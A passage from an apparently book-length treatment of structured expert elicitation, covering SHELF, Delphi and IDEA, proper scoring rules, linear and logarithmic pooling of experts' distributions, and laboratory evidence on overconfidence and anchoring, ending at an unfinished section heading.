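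Experts usually still disagree after discussing a question. In SHELF, they are asked to judge what a rational impartial observer (RIO) might reasonably believe after seeing all their private judgements and hearing the discussion. They don't have to adopt that belief themselves. The RIO would not agree completely with any one expert, but would see some merit in every opinion and give more weight to the more persuasive arguments.

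Agreeing on a single distribution in this way answers a question that O'Hagan raises about any method of combining experts: whose probability distribution is the result? If a probability is a person's degree of belief, an average of five people's distributions is not what any of the five believes, and it need not be what anyone else believes either. The agreed distribution at least represents one person's beliefs, although that person is imaginary.

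RIO's weights still come from the experts, who must judge how persuasive their own arguments were. A fluent speaker may seem more persuasive than a better-informed one. O'Hagan, who helped develop the method, reports that in his experience experts have never failed to agree on RIO's distribution, but his rules for invitations keep out the people most likely to refuse to agree. According to Hanea and colleagues, later descriptions of SHELF allow the diverging opinions to be averaged when the experts cannot agree. It is then again unclear whose distribution the result represents.

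To obtain RIO's distribution, O'Hagan picked three values of X and asked the group how probable RIO would think it that X lay above or below each. The facilitator places the outer two where he expects a probability of 0.2 to 0.3 beyond each, and the middle one where he expects about 0.4 or 0.6 below it, because 0.5 is too easy an answer. The format changes at this stage because experts asked to name RIO's median would probably negotiate a compromise between their own medians. The private round does not use this format, because the facilitator's values would influence people who had not yet formed a view.

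### The probability of a rise above 4%

The group gave a probability of 0.2 that the rate of long-term conditions would rise by more than 4%. O'Hagan thinks this looks small, since only one of the five experts had privately given a probability below 0.25. Even if that expert had thought such a rise impossible, a simple average of the private probabilities would have been at least 4 × 0.25 / 5 = 0.2. After discussion, the group therefore settled on the lowest value that averaging could have produced.

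When a group is more certain than its members' private answers would justify, the facilitator should suspect groupthink, in which the wish to agree makes people overconfident. O'Hagan writes that someone questioned the 0.2 and that the experts had reasons for keeping it, but the written record omits both the challenge and the reasons. He concedes that a reader "will rightly wonder" whether the final judgements are fully defensible.

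The last step was to fit a curve to the three probabilities. The group first tried a Student-t distribution but rejected it because it is symmetric and the experts' judgements were not. They settled on a lognormal distribution shifted to start at −2, so that X + 2 is lognormal. With only two adjustable parameters, it could not match all three probabilities exactly.

O'Hagan pointed out that the curve assigned zero probability to a fall of more than 2% in the rate. The experts accepted this as a reasonable approximation of RIO's view. It is probably harmless for planners who worry mainly about a staff shortage, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know how much prevention might save.

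Cave and colleagues show the distribution for people aged 40 to 65, which has a median of 4.25 and quartiles of 2.6 and 6.9. The upper quartile is further from the median than the lower one, so a symmetric curve would have been a poor choice here too. The team ran the project's simulation many times with random draws from distributions like this one to find out how uncertain the future demand for health workers was.

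### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, the experts do not meet. If Horizon 2035 had used it, each of the five would have answered a questionnaire, received an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answered again, perhaps several times. An analyst would then have averaged their final distributions. Nobody can dominate the group or defer to its most senior member, so O'Hagan's rule against inviting deferential people does not apply. But the epidemiologist could not have questioned the statistician about a model.

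In the traditional Delphi method, experts give only estimates. EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) adapts the method to produce distributions, with experts giving a plausible range, then a median, then quartiles, as in SHELF. O'Hagan and Oakley were both in the working group that prepared the guidance, which may explain the similarity.

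IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a version of Delphi with exactly two rounds and more discussion. The experts answer privately, discuss the results with a facilitator, and answer privately again. They can consider each other's arguments without having to agree.

| Step | SHELF | EFSA's Delphi | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | Private | Private, by questionnaire | Private |
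| What the experts then see | Everyone's answers | A summary of the group's answers, without names | The group's answers, without names |
| Exchange of arguments | Open discussion with a facilitator | Strictly limited | Discussion with a facilitator |
| Later answers | One set, agreed on RIO's behalf | Private, for one or more further rounds | Private, in one further round |
| Final distribution | A curve fitted to the agreed answers | An average, usually with equal weights | An average, with equal weights or weights from seed questions |

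The Classical Model goes further than any of these and has no discussion between experts at all.

EFSA's first attempt at a probabilistic Delphi failed. The experts received detailed instructions by email, and their answers showed that they had either not read them or not fully understood them. In a workshop, the facilitator could have noticed a confused quartile estimate and asked about it immediately.

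The failure prompted O'Hagan to write an online course for experts. O'Hagan says in *Probabilistic judgements e-learning* that the course's five modules should take no more than two hours. Many of the examples concern whales and other marine mammals because the US Office of Naval Research paid for the course through a project on how shipping and wind farms disturb them. EFSA now offers experts a tutorial too. Experts who skip a long email may also skip a course.

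The choice between these procedures rests mostly on judgement. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues compare five protocols for use in healthcare, including SHELF, IDEA and a modified Delphi, and note that no prescriptive guidance is available. Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to compare the main protocols properly.

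### When two quantities move together

The formula for N is easy to use because O'Hagan treated its three parts as independent. Two quantities are independent for an expert if learning the value of one would not change their beliefs about the other. O'Hagan's example is the date of the next British general election and the date of the next lunar eclipse visible from his home. In SHELF, the experts decide whether RIO would regard two quantities as independent. When the final distribution is an average of the experts' distributions, there is no RIO, so the analyst or client has to assume independence on the experts' behalf.

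Many quantities are not independent. Suppose a company wants distributions for the shares of patients who recover with and without a new drug. If the patients turn out to be sicker than expected, both shares will be low. Separate distributions leave out this link, so the company would misjudge how uncertain the difference between the shares is.

Often the best solution is to redefine the quantities. The experts could judge the share of patients who recover without the drug and then the difference the drug makes. If learning the first would not change their view of the second, they can judge the two separately, and the analyst can add them to get the share who recover with the drug. O'Hagan calls this elaboration, and the split of N into three parts is another example.

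If no redefinition works, the experts have to judge the link itself. In SHELF they can give the concordance probability c, the chance that both quantities fall on the same side of their medians. The software turns c into a correlation r, as described earlier, and uses r in a Gaussian copula. A copula is the part of a joint distribution that ties the separate distributions together. The simulation runs as follows:

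1. Draw two numbers, z₁ and z₂, from standard normal distributions with correlation r.
2. Convert each into a probability, pᵢ = Φ(zᵢ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.
3. Read off the value at p₁ from the expert's curve for the first quantity, and the value at p₂ from the curve for the second.

Repeated many times, this gives pairs that follow both of the expert's curves and have the stated concordance.

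With three or more quantities, an expert's answers can be inconsistent. Suppose an expert gives a concordance of 0.9 for A and B, 0.9 for B and C, and 0.5 for A and C. A and C can fall on opposite sides of their medians only if A and B do, or B and C do. That happens at most 20% of the time, so the concordance of A and C must be at least 0.8. The software would detect that the three correlations do not form a valid matrix, and the facilitator would have to help the expert decide which answer to change.

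The concordance probability also concerns only the medians. The Gaussian copula determines the rest of the dependence between two quantities, and it makes that dependence weaken towards the extremes. It would be a poor model for an expert who thinks the quantities are related mainly in a disaster.

Version 4 of SHELF added forms for the extension method, in which the experts judge one quantity and then judge another, assuming particular values for the first. *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest* (Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the extension and copula methods on an asthma example from drug development. For shares that must add up to 1, SHELF instead fits a beta distribution to each share and then finds the Dirichlet distribution (a joint distribution for such shares) that is closest to all of them.

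Judging a quantity given an assumed value of another is appreciably harder than judging one quantity alone. O'Hagan says there is essentially no research on which questions about pairs of quantities experts understand best. He regards the standard joint distributions as unreliable for more than four or five dependent quantities.

### Too many quantities

A risk model may have fifty uncertain inputs, and experts have limited time. Hanea and colleagues cite advice that 20 questions a day is reasonable. Some practitioners ask many more, but nobody seems to have measured how the number of questions affects the quality of the answers.

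EFSA's guidance recommends a quick first pass, called minimal assessment. The team running the elicitation gives each quantity a best estimate m and a rough margin s, so that the true value is "likely" to lie between m − s and m + s. They run the model with every quantity at its m, then move one quantity at a time to m − s and m + s and note how far the result shifts. In the Horizon formula, for example, margins of 2% for r, 5% for P, and 3 percentage points around a best estimate of 2% for X would shift N by about 2%, 5% and 3% respectively. The team takes the quantities that shift the result most to the experts. For the others, a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s is enough.

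This saves a lot of work, but it depends on the first rough margins. If the team is overconfident about an input and gives it a small s, that input will look unimportant and the team will never ask an expert about it. Moving one quantity at a time can also miss a pair of inputs that matter only when both are extreme.

Horizon 2035 took other shortcuts. The project needed the change in the rate for every age group, but the workshop elicited it for only three: under 18, 40 to 65, and over 85. A quadratic curve through these three gave the changes for the ages in between. The experts thought the three groups were far enough apart for RIO to treat them as independent. The groups may not be independent, because a change in how doctors diagnose diabetes could move the rates for middle-aged and very old people together. If it did, total demand would be more uncertain than the model showed.

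The project team also wanted forecasts under several scenarios besides "business as now". A few days after the workshop, the experts received a questionnaire about these scenarios as the first step of a Delphi. By then they had spent a day practising the judgements, unlike the experts in EFSA's failed attempt.

### What a written record can establish

SHELF's forms both guide and document the meeting. The SHELF1 form lists the people present, their expertise, any conflicts of interest and the training they received. A SHELF2 form for each quantity records the definition, the private judgements, a summary of the discussion, the group's probabilities and the fitted curve. These records help distinguish elicitation from informal advice. Sahlin (2024), in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, quotes EFSA's definition of elicitation as a "systematic, documented and reviewable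 process". Forsyth, Uttley and Wong (2025), in *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, note that people often see experts' judgements as "best guesses" because the methods are not transparent.

Without the form, nobody outside the room could have noticed the problem with the 0.2. A reader who distrusts that figure can combine the experts' private answers differently and see whether the workforce plan changes. The form leaves out who said what, which lets experts speak freely. But a reader who learns from SHELF1 that one expert has a conflict of interest can't check whether that expert's argument changed the group's judgement.

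Even a complete record would not show whether another group would have reached the same curve. Wintle and colleagues point out that experts don't carry finished probability distributions in their heads, and that the procedure partly shapes what they say. Five other experts with the same dossier, or the same five with another facilitator, might have put the probability of a rise above 4% at 0.35 and left an equally thorough record.

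The record can't show that the distribution is accurate either, and the true figure for 2035 will be only one outcome to judge it by.

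## What theory says about scoring and combining experts

Before an elicitation begins, its designers have to make two decisions that they cannot settle from the written record. If they plan to score the experts, the scoring rule should give nobody a reason to misreport a belief. Unless the experts will meet and agree on one distribution, as in SHELF, the designers also need a formula for combining several distributions into one. Mathematical theory can help considerably with both decisions, even without data on how well experts perform.

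### Scores that reward an honest answer

A scoring rule turns an expert's stated distribution and the true value into a number. The rule is proper if experts can't improve their expected score by stating something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if doing so always makes their expected score worse.

Suppose Clara, an engineer, believes there is a 70% chance that customs officers will hold the hospital's spare part. She states a probability p. The quadratic rule gives her a penalty of (1 − p)² if they hold it and p² if they don't, so the penalty she expects is

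0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21.

This is smallest when p = 0.7, her real belief. If the penalty were just the gap between p and the outcome, she would expect a penalty of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p. That falls as p rises to 1, so she would do best to claim certainty.

| Probability Clara states | Expected penalty, quadratic rule | Expected penalty, simple gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
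| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The quadratic rule also rewards knowledge. If Clara had better information and rightly believed the probability was 95%, her expected penalty for an honest answer would be 0.0475 instead of 0.21.

Proper scoring rules also exist for intervals. One such rule for a 90% credible interval sets the penalty at the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. Raising the upper end by a minute always adds one minute to the penalty, but removes 20 if the true value lies higher still. The expected gain and loss balance when the probability of a higher value is 1 in 20, so an expert minimizes the expected penalty by honestly reporting their 95% quantile as the upper end. Ben's five-minute intervals for the drive would incur a small penalty for width and a large one for his misses.

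Two proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose 100 events all happen, and one forecaster gave 99 of them a probability of 1 and the last a probability of 0, while another gave each a probability of 0.5. Their average quadratic penalties are 0.01 and 0.25, so the first forecaster does better. The logarithmic rule, with penalty −ln p, is also strictly proper, but it gives the first forecaster an infinite penalty for the event they had ruled out. Which rule is better depends on how much it matters when someone calls a possible event impossible.

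Propriety also assumes that experts care about their expected score. An expert who only wants to beat fifty rivals may do better by exaggerating, because an extreme answer comes first more often than a moderate one. Cooke notes in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (2022) that the product of scores the Classical Model uses for its weights is strictly proper only asymptotically, with many seed questions.

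### Three ways to average two experts

Suppose the hospital asks both Clara and a colleague, Daniel, how many days the part will take. Both give normal distributions with standard deviation 1, but Clara's mean is 10 and Daniel's is 20. Each expert i gets a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1.

The linear pool averages the experts' densities, the heights of their curves, at each value x:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x)

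The logarithmic pool multiplies them, with the weights as powers, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1:

f(x) ∝ Π fᵢ(x)^wᵢ

Quantile averaging works from probability to value. It takes the average of the experts' 5% quantiles, the average of their medians, and so on for every probability p:

Q(p) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(p)

| Method, equal weights | Both standard deviations are 1 | Daniel's standard deviation is 3 |
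|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Peaks at 10 and 20, mean 15, standard deviation 5.1 | Mean 15, standard deviation 5.5 |
| Logarithmic pool | Normal, mean 15, standard deviation 1 | Normal, mean 11, standard deviation 1.3 |
| Quantile averaging | Normal, mean 15, standard deviation 1 | Normal, mean 15, standard deviation 2 |

The variance of the linear pool is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. For two equally weighted experts with means of 10 and 20 and an average variance of 1, the pool's variance is 1 + (20 − 10)²/4 = 26, so its standard deviation is about 5.1.

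Someone who adopts the linear pool believes that either Clara or Daniel is right, with equal probability, and so expects the part to arrive around day 10 or day 20, and almost certainly not on day 15. Someone who adopts the quantile average believes that both engineers are wrong by five days in opposite directions, and is as sure of day 15 as each engineer was of their own figure. The 90% interval of the quantile average runs from about 13.4 to 16.6 days, a range to which Clara and Daniel each give a probability of about 1 in 2,500.

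Cooke proves that the variance of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts' means are. If Daniel had said 200 days, the result would still have a standard deviation of 1. *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for structured expert judgement* (Hartley, 2020) works through a similar case in which one expert spreads the probability evenly from 0 to 5 and the other from 5 to 15. The quantile average runs from 2.5 to 10, so it rules out every value below 2.5, although the first expert put half of the probability there.

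The linear pool can err the other way, by being too wide, so this case against averaging quantiles is not decisive. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler point out that the two methods have the same mean and that the quantile average always has the lower variance, and they argue that it can give the better forecast. Suppose the part's delay differs from its usual length for two unrelated reasons, customs and road traffic, each with a standard deviation of one day. Clara knows exactly what customs will do and nothing about the traffic, while Daniel knows exactly what the traffic will do and nothing about customs. Both state a standard deviation of one day, and both are perfectly calibrated. If we forecast the delay with the midpoint of their two means, the error has a standard deviation of only about 0.7 days, because each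 engineer knows something the other doesn't. The linear pool typically has a standard deviation of about 1.2 days and the quantile average has one of 1 day, so both are too wide, but the quantile average is closer.

The choice depends on why the experts disagree. If they have different information about the same quantity, the linear pool overstates the uncertainty. But in that case the two means would usually be within three days of each other. If the means are ten days apart and both engineers claim to be accurate to a day or two, at least one of them is badly wrong, and a narrow distribution between the two means is hard to defend. In data from past studies, quantile averages have often been overconfident. Trimming is a compromise in which the analyst drops some of the distributions, such as the outermost ones, before averaging. Taylor and Meng describe it as a flexible way to control the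 spread.

Cooke does recommend quantile averaging for one task, interpolating between distributions that describe different quantities. Suppose experts have judged how widely a plume spreads 10 and 20 kilometres from its source, and an analyst needs the spread at 15. Uncertainty should normally grow with distance, so the variance at 15 kilometres should fall between the other two. A linear pool of the two distributions, however, can have a larger variance than the one at 20 kilometres.

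For the probability of a single event, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the experts' odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, considers one expert who says 10% and another who says 1%. It puts the geometric answer at about 3.2% and argues for the plain average, or linear pool, which gives 5.5%. The two pools can differ by a much larger factor for rare disasters. If one expert in five says 1% and the other four say one in a million, the linear pool gives 0.2% and the logarithmic pool about 0.0006%. The lone expert all but determines the linear pool, while a single expert who says zero makes the logarithmic pool zero. This is a practical danger because the zero may come from the software. If the analyst fits one expert's answers with a bounded beta, the logarithmic pool will rule out everything beyond that expert's limits, whatever the others think.

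### Two reasonable requirements that conflict

One way to choose a pooling rule is to list the properties it should have. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan cites Simon French, who reported in 1985 that no fixed pooling rule can satisfy two reasonable consistency requirements. The usual two requirements concern the order in which the analyst carries out the steps.

External Bayesianity requires that pooling experts' probabilities and then updating on new evidence give the same result as updating first and then pooling. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) traces the name to Madansky in 1964. Suppose Clara gives an 80% chance that customs will hold the part, and Daniel gives 20%. The tracking website then shows a warning, which both agree appears for 80% of held parts and 20% of others. The warning therefore multiplies the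 odds of a hold by four.

If the analyst pools linearly first, the average is 50%, and the warning raises it to 80%. If the experts update on the warning first, Clara's probability rises to 94% and Daniel's to 50%, and the average is 72%. The logarithmic pool gives 80% in either order. Christian Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem* (1984) that, under certain mathematical conditions, it is the only formula whose result never depends on the order.

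The other requirement, marginalisation, is that merging categories before or after pooling gives the same result. Suppose Clara and Daniel now both say that there is a 50% chance of a hold. Clara splits this into 45% for paperwork and 5% for a physical inspection, and Daniel does the reverse. The logarithmic pool of the three outcomes gives 62.5% to no hold and 18.75% to each kind of hold, so the chance of a hold is 37.5%. If the analyst had asked only about holds in general, the logarithmic pool would have given 50%. The linear pool gives 50% either way, and McConway showed that it is the only kind of formula that meets this requirement when there are three or more possible outcomes.

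Each requirement leads to a different formula. The formulas coincide only when one expert has all the weight, and Genest showed that a rule can meet two appealing requirements of this kind only by ignoring every opinion but one.

French's result applies only to linear pools with fixed weights. The pool fails in the website warning example because Clara and Daniel keep equal weights, even though Clara's beliefs gave the warning a probability of 68% and Daniel's gave it 32%. If the analyst changes the weights to 0.68 and 0.32, the weighted average of 94% and 50% becomes 80%, the same as pooling first. A linear pool can therefore meet both requirements if the analyst adjusts the weights for how well each expert predicted the evidence.

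How much the conflict matters depends on how the distribution will be used. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) defend the learning requirement with a Dutch book argument, in which anyone who revises probabilities in another way can be led into a series of bets that is certain to lose money. That matters for a body that will keep making decisions as data arrive. An agency that needs one distribution for one report may care more that its answer doesn't depend on how finely someone divided the categories.

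### Treating the experts' statements as data

Formulas like these take the experts' curves at face value. *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler, describes a decision maker who knows little about a quantity, asks several experts, and must form a single distribution from their answers. In 1974 the decision analyst Peter Morris proposed that this person treat whatever the experts say as data, like the readings of an instrument, and apply Bayes' theorem:

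p(x | e₁, e₂) ∝ L(e₁, e₂ | x) π(x)

Here π(x) is the decision maker's prior, e₁ and e₂ are the experts' statements, and the likelihood L is the probability that the experts would make those statements if the true value were x.

Suppose the hospital's manager has no view of her own about the delay. She thinks that each engineer's estimate misses the truth by a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s, and that the two errors have correlation ρ. Her distribution for the delay is then normal with mean 15 and variance s²(1 + ρ)/2.

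| What the manager assumes | Standard deviation of her distribution |
|---|---|
| Errors of 1 day, independent | 0.7 |
| Errors of 1 day, correlation 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Errors of 5 days, independent | 3.5 |
| Errors of 5 days, correlation 0.5 | 4.3 |

The top row accepts Clara's and Daniel's stated uncertainties and treats their errors as independent, so the combined estimate is more certain than either of theirs. But independent one-day errors would almost never put their estimates ten days apart, a gap of about seven standard deviations, so the manager has good reason to reject that row. Correlation matters even more with a large panel. If every pair of experts has a correlation of 0.5, no number of them can tell her more than two independent experts would.

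This approach can correct an expert's answers, whereas pooling can only change their weight. If the manager knows that Daniel always overestimates by five days, she can subtract five. She can also widen an overconfident expert's intervals. In *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement* (2020), Hartley and French multiply the distance from the expert's median M to each end of the interval by a factor α, so that the lower end L becomes M − α(M − L). They estimate the factors from the expert's answers to seed questions. With α = 3, Clara's 90% interval of 8.4 to 11.6 days becomes 5.1 to 14.9. With only three quantiles per question, they can correct the spread or the median, but not both.

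Analysts have nevertheless used Bayesian methods much less than pools. Hartley and French attribute this to the methods' sensitivity to their inputs and, above all, to the difficulty of specifying the likelihood. In principle, for every possible delay, the manager needs the probability that Clara would draw one curve and Daniel another. Early models avoided the problem by treating experts as interchangeable and ignoring their calibration, which often produced very narrow, overconfident results like those in the top row of the table. Hartley and French group experts with similar judgements, so that five people who think alike don't count as five separate sources.

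They also mention an objection of principle, that experts may feel less accountable for their numbers if they know an analyst will adjust them. But an analyst who knows that an expert is overconfident and leaves the numbers alone discards information. In public policy, an agency would also have to defend its likelihood to the people whose judgements it had discounted.

### Morgan's advice against combining

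Morgan generally prefers to show the range of experts' judgements rather than combine them, because when experts rely on very different models of the science, the combined distribution may represent nobody's view. He says one should definitely not use a combined distribution as an input to a non-linear model. Hartley also expects pooling the inputs to give a different answer from pooling the outputs unless the model is linear.

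With one input and a linear pool, this is not so. Let the model be any function g. The probability that g(x) falls below some level c under the pool is

P(g(x) ≤ c) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(g(x) ≤ c),

which is exactly the pool of the experts' separate outputs. Suppose the cost of the delay grows with its square. Clara's mean for x² is 10² + 1 = 101 and Daniel's is 401, so the average is 251. Running the pooled distribution through the model gives 15² + 26 = 251 as well. Quantile averaging does fail here. Its mean for the squared delay is 226 and its median is 225, whereas averaging the medians of the two outputs gives 250.

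When a quantity depends on two inputs, pooling the experts' views on each input separately can distort the result. Suppose the hospital's bill is the number of weeks it rents a replacement times the weekly rent. Clara is sure of one week at £1,000. Daniel thinks there is a shortage, and is sure of three weeks at £3,000 each. Their bills are £1,000 and £9,000, and weighting them equally gives a mean of £5,000. But if the analyst pools the weeks and the rents separately and draws them independently, the four equally likely bills are £1,000, £3,000, £3,000 and £9,000. The mean falls to £4,000, the chance of a £9,000 bill falls from a half to a quarter, and half the probability goes to a £3,000 bill, which neither engineer thinks possible.

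The same mistake can make experts appear to disagree when they don't. If Clara expected one week at £3,000 a week and Daniel three weeks at £1,000 a week, both would predict a bill of £3,000, but the separate pools would still include a one-in-four chance of £9,000. Linear models are also affected. If the model added two costs, which Clara put at 1 each and Daniel at 3 each, the mean would be right but the standard deviation would be 1.4 instead of 2.

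The error comes from breaking up each expert's set of answers. To avoid it, the analyst can, in each run of the simulation, pick an expert at random according to the weights and draw every input from that expert's distributions. This works for any model, but it requires every expert to judge every input. If one panel judges the delay and another the rent, the analyst has to decide how views in one panel relate to views in the other.

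Morgan's more general reason still holds after this repair. A curve with peaks at 10 and 20 shows that two engineers disagree, and a report that gives only its mean of 15 leaves that out. The decision maker should therefore see the separate curves. But if those curves point to different decisions, showing them only postpones the combining, because someone then has to give one expert more weight than another, perhaps without saying so. As with the choice between fitted curves, the analyst can rerun the decision with each expert's distribution, and if the decision stays the same, there is no need to pool them.

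### Whose distribution is it?

O'Hagan's question of whose beliefs a combined distribution represents has a different answer for each method. In SHELF, they are the beliefs of a rational impartial observer. In Morris's approach, they are the beliefs of the decision maker, whose prior and likelihood produced the distribution. When the decision maker is remote from the analysis, Hartley and French substitute a "rational scientist" who starts with as little prior opinion as possible. Like SHELF's observer, this scientist is hypothetical, and somebody still has to choose the likelihood.

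Hartley names whoever chose the formula as the owner of a pool. This makes someone responsible for the number, but that person need not believe it. A linear pool could be someone's belief if they thought exactly one of the experts had the right distribution and used each expert's weight as the probability that it was theirs. Few people think that about a panel of five, and anyone who did would have to shift the weights as evidence came in, as with the website warning.

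In *Probabilistic opinion pooling with imprecise probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana use the impossibility results to argue that a group's opinion need not be a single distribution. The group's opinion could then consist of both Clara's and Daniel's curves, kept separate, which would suit Morgan. However, a set of distributions can leave two courses of action unranked.

For the Delft school, the combined distribution need not represent anyone's beliefs. Cooke treats it as a statistical hypothesis, which true values can contradict. On that view, the part arriving on day 15 would be evidence against the linear pool and against Clara's and Daniel's distributions.

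## Laboratory experiments on how people state uncertainty

Every formula for combining Clara's and Daniel's distributions uses the uncertainty that each engineer stated, a standard deviation of one day. Psychologists have tested how far such statements can be trusted, mostly by asking volunteers about quantities whose true values the experimenters know.

### Intervals that miss too often

A 98% credible interval should miss the true value 2% of the time. Morgan and Henrion's 1990 book *Uncertainty* summarises 21 studies of such intervals, covering more than 10,000 questions in all. The participants missed far more than 2% of the time, because their intervals were too narrow. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan mentions studies of 95% intervals in which perhaps as few as 65% contained the true value.

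People seem to be better at estimating the probability of a given interval than at supplying an interval for a given probability. The psychologist Peter Juslin and his colleagues attribute this to the small number of cases a person can recall. Suppose Morgan's colleague remembers four drives to the airport and gives the shortest and longest as his 95% interval. If the next drive resembles the others, it has only a 60% chance of falling between them. With n remembered drives the chance is (n − 1)/(n + 1), so he would need to remember 39 to reach 95%. But if Morgan names an interval, such as 30 to 60 minutes, and asks how probable it is, the colleague can report the share of his remembered drives that fall inside it. With only four drives this estimate is rough, but it is right on average.

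Changing how the question is asked also reduces overconfidence. Soll and Klayman found that students who gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a median in separate steps were less overconfident than students who gave a single 80% interval. Each step makes people search their memory for something different. Haran and colleagues reduced overconfidence further by asking people for the probability of each of several ranges of local temperature. Ferretti and colleagues reduced it among environmental science students by having them think of reasons why their limits for sea level rise might be wrong. O'Hagan similarly asks an expert to imagine a report of a value just above U.

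Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) added a fourth step to the three. Epidemiologists and ecologists gave a lowest value, a highest value and a best estimate, then said how likely the true value was to lie in their range. They could then revise the range. This widened the ranges further.

Experts who give the fourth answer also don't have to aim for a fixed probability. Suppose Clara gives a best estimate of 10 days and a range of 8 to 12, and says she is 60% sure the true value is in that range. An analyst who wants a 90% interval has to widen the range. Widening it in proportion, by 0.9/0.6, gives 7 to 13 days, while fitting a normal curve to her answers gives about 6 to 14. The extra width comes from the analyst's method, as it did with the fitted tails.

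### Numbers and categories that come with the question

People asked for a number tend to start from one already in mind and adjust it too little, an effect called anchoring. O'Hagan tested this on participants in ten of his courses over four years. He told them that 18.8 million people in England and Wales had given an answer other than Christian to the religion question in the 2011 census. He then asked how probable it was that more than 8 million of them were Muslim, and then that more than 2 million were.

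Participants saw the two questions in random order, with about 90 people in each group. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher average probabilities on both questions. The pattern appeared in all ten courses, except for one reversal in one course. The participants were not a random sample of any population, but the random order makes it hard to explain the difference by anything other than which question came first. The result supports O'Hagan's rule that a facilitator should not suggest values to the experts in the private round.

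The categories listed in a question also affect the probabilities people give. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. One group divided the probability among seven kinds of fault. Another group saw only three of these, plus "all other problems", and gave those three higher probabilities than the first group had. People seem to compromise between their beliefs and an even spread over the categories they see, a tendency psychologists call the range–frequency compromise.

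O'Hagan tested for the same effect in forecasts of how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. Participants saw China's totals from all previous Games and gave probabilities for ranges of ten medals. Some had "less than 60" as their lowest category and gave it 0.077 on average. Others saw it split into "between 50 and 59" and "less than 50", and gave the two parts 0.104 in total. O'Hagan treats this as suggestive because only one course took part. If the effect is real, a facilitator using the roulette format can raise the stated chance of a rare outcome by about a third by splitting the category that contains it.

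In his third exercise, he varied the wording used to ask for an upper limit. Participants imagined driving a taxi from Great Missenden to Heathrow on a Friday afternoon, a journey of 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some first gave a time that they were 95% confident of beating, and others a "plausible" upper bound that they were almost sure of beating. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. This was again a single small sample, but it suggests that people take "95%" to mean "very likely" and would give much the same limit for 99%. This is a problem for anyone who treats the ends of a range as exact quantiles, as EFSA's plant health panel does.

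Availability is the tendency to judge an event more probable when examples come to mind easily. Train crashes make headlines and most car crashes do not, so people underestimate the danger of driving. SHELF's evidence dossier is a sensible response, but evidence that the bias exists does not establish that the dossier reduces it.

### Students with identical information

Many of these experiments use almanac questions, which ask for facts that can be looked up, such as the length of a river. Nobody knows how unsure a particular volunteer should be about such a fact, so a wide interval could mean that she knows little or that she handles probabilities badly.

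Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, avoided this problem by giving everyone the same information. Their 72 participants were University of York students, mostly of nursing, midwifery and medicine. Each played a computer game (described in *Supplementary material 2*). Every day the student was shown 6 to 13 patients, chose one of two pills for them, and then saw how many got better. Afterwards the student gave a distribution for the share of all patients whom the better pill would help. Students earned more for accurate answers and for dropping the worse pill early.

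The game was the students' only source of information, so Bojke and colleagues could use Bayes' theorem to calculate the distribution that a perfect observer would hold. In the strong-evidence condition, students saw 25 days of results from a pill with a constant success rate. In the weak-evidence condition, they saw only 10 days of results, and the success rate changed from day to day. Each student faced both conditions with the quartile format (which health researchers call bisection) and with roulette, which produced 288 distributions in total. *Supplementary material 3* gives the average ratio of the students' stated standard deviation to the perfect observer's, where 1 is ideal.

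| Condition | Quartile format | Roulette format |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Weak evidence | 0.59 | 0.52 |

The students were too unsure when they had a lot of evidence and too sure when they had little. Their underconfidence was smaller than a comparison with a perfect observer suggests. Over 25 days a student saw about 240 patients, and a perfect observer who had counted them all would be uncertain by only about 3 percentage points. But the designers varied the number of patients to make counting difficult, and the students' central estimates missed the perfect observer's by between 5 and 6 points on average, so they were right to be less sure. Their stated uncertainty was at most twice as large as their actual errors justified. Their overconfidence under weak evidence was worse than it looks, because there their estimates missed by 9 or 10 points.

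Neither the roulette nor the quartile format gave more accurate central estimates. The roulette distributions were narrower, by roughly 15% under weak evidence and 23% under strong evidence. The quartile format was therefore more accurate when the students were overconfident, and roulette when they were underconfident, the reverse of what Bojke and colleagues had predicted. The narrower roulette distributions are also hard to reconcile with O'Hagan's worry that people spread their chips too evenly. In measures of overall accuracy, the differences between the formats were small compared with those between students. Of the 72 students, 47 chose roulette for any future exercise.

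Earlier comparisons conflict. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* lists several studies in which roulette, where people spread chips over a range of values, improved accuracy and countered overconfidence. Abbas and colleagues had students forecast local temperatures and the Dow Jones index, and found less overconfidence when the students gave probabilities for fixed values than when they gave values for fixed probabilities. Ferretti and colleagues found little improvement from the same change. The results may conflict partly because the studies compared different methods. Roulette can easily outperform a simple request for an interval without outperforming three careful questions about quartiles.

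### Answering for patients one has not seen

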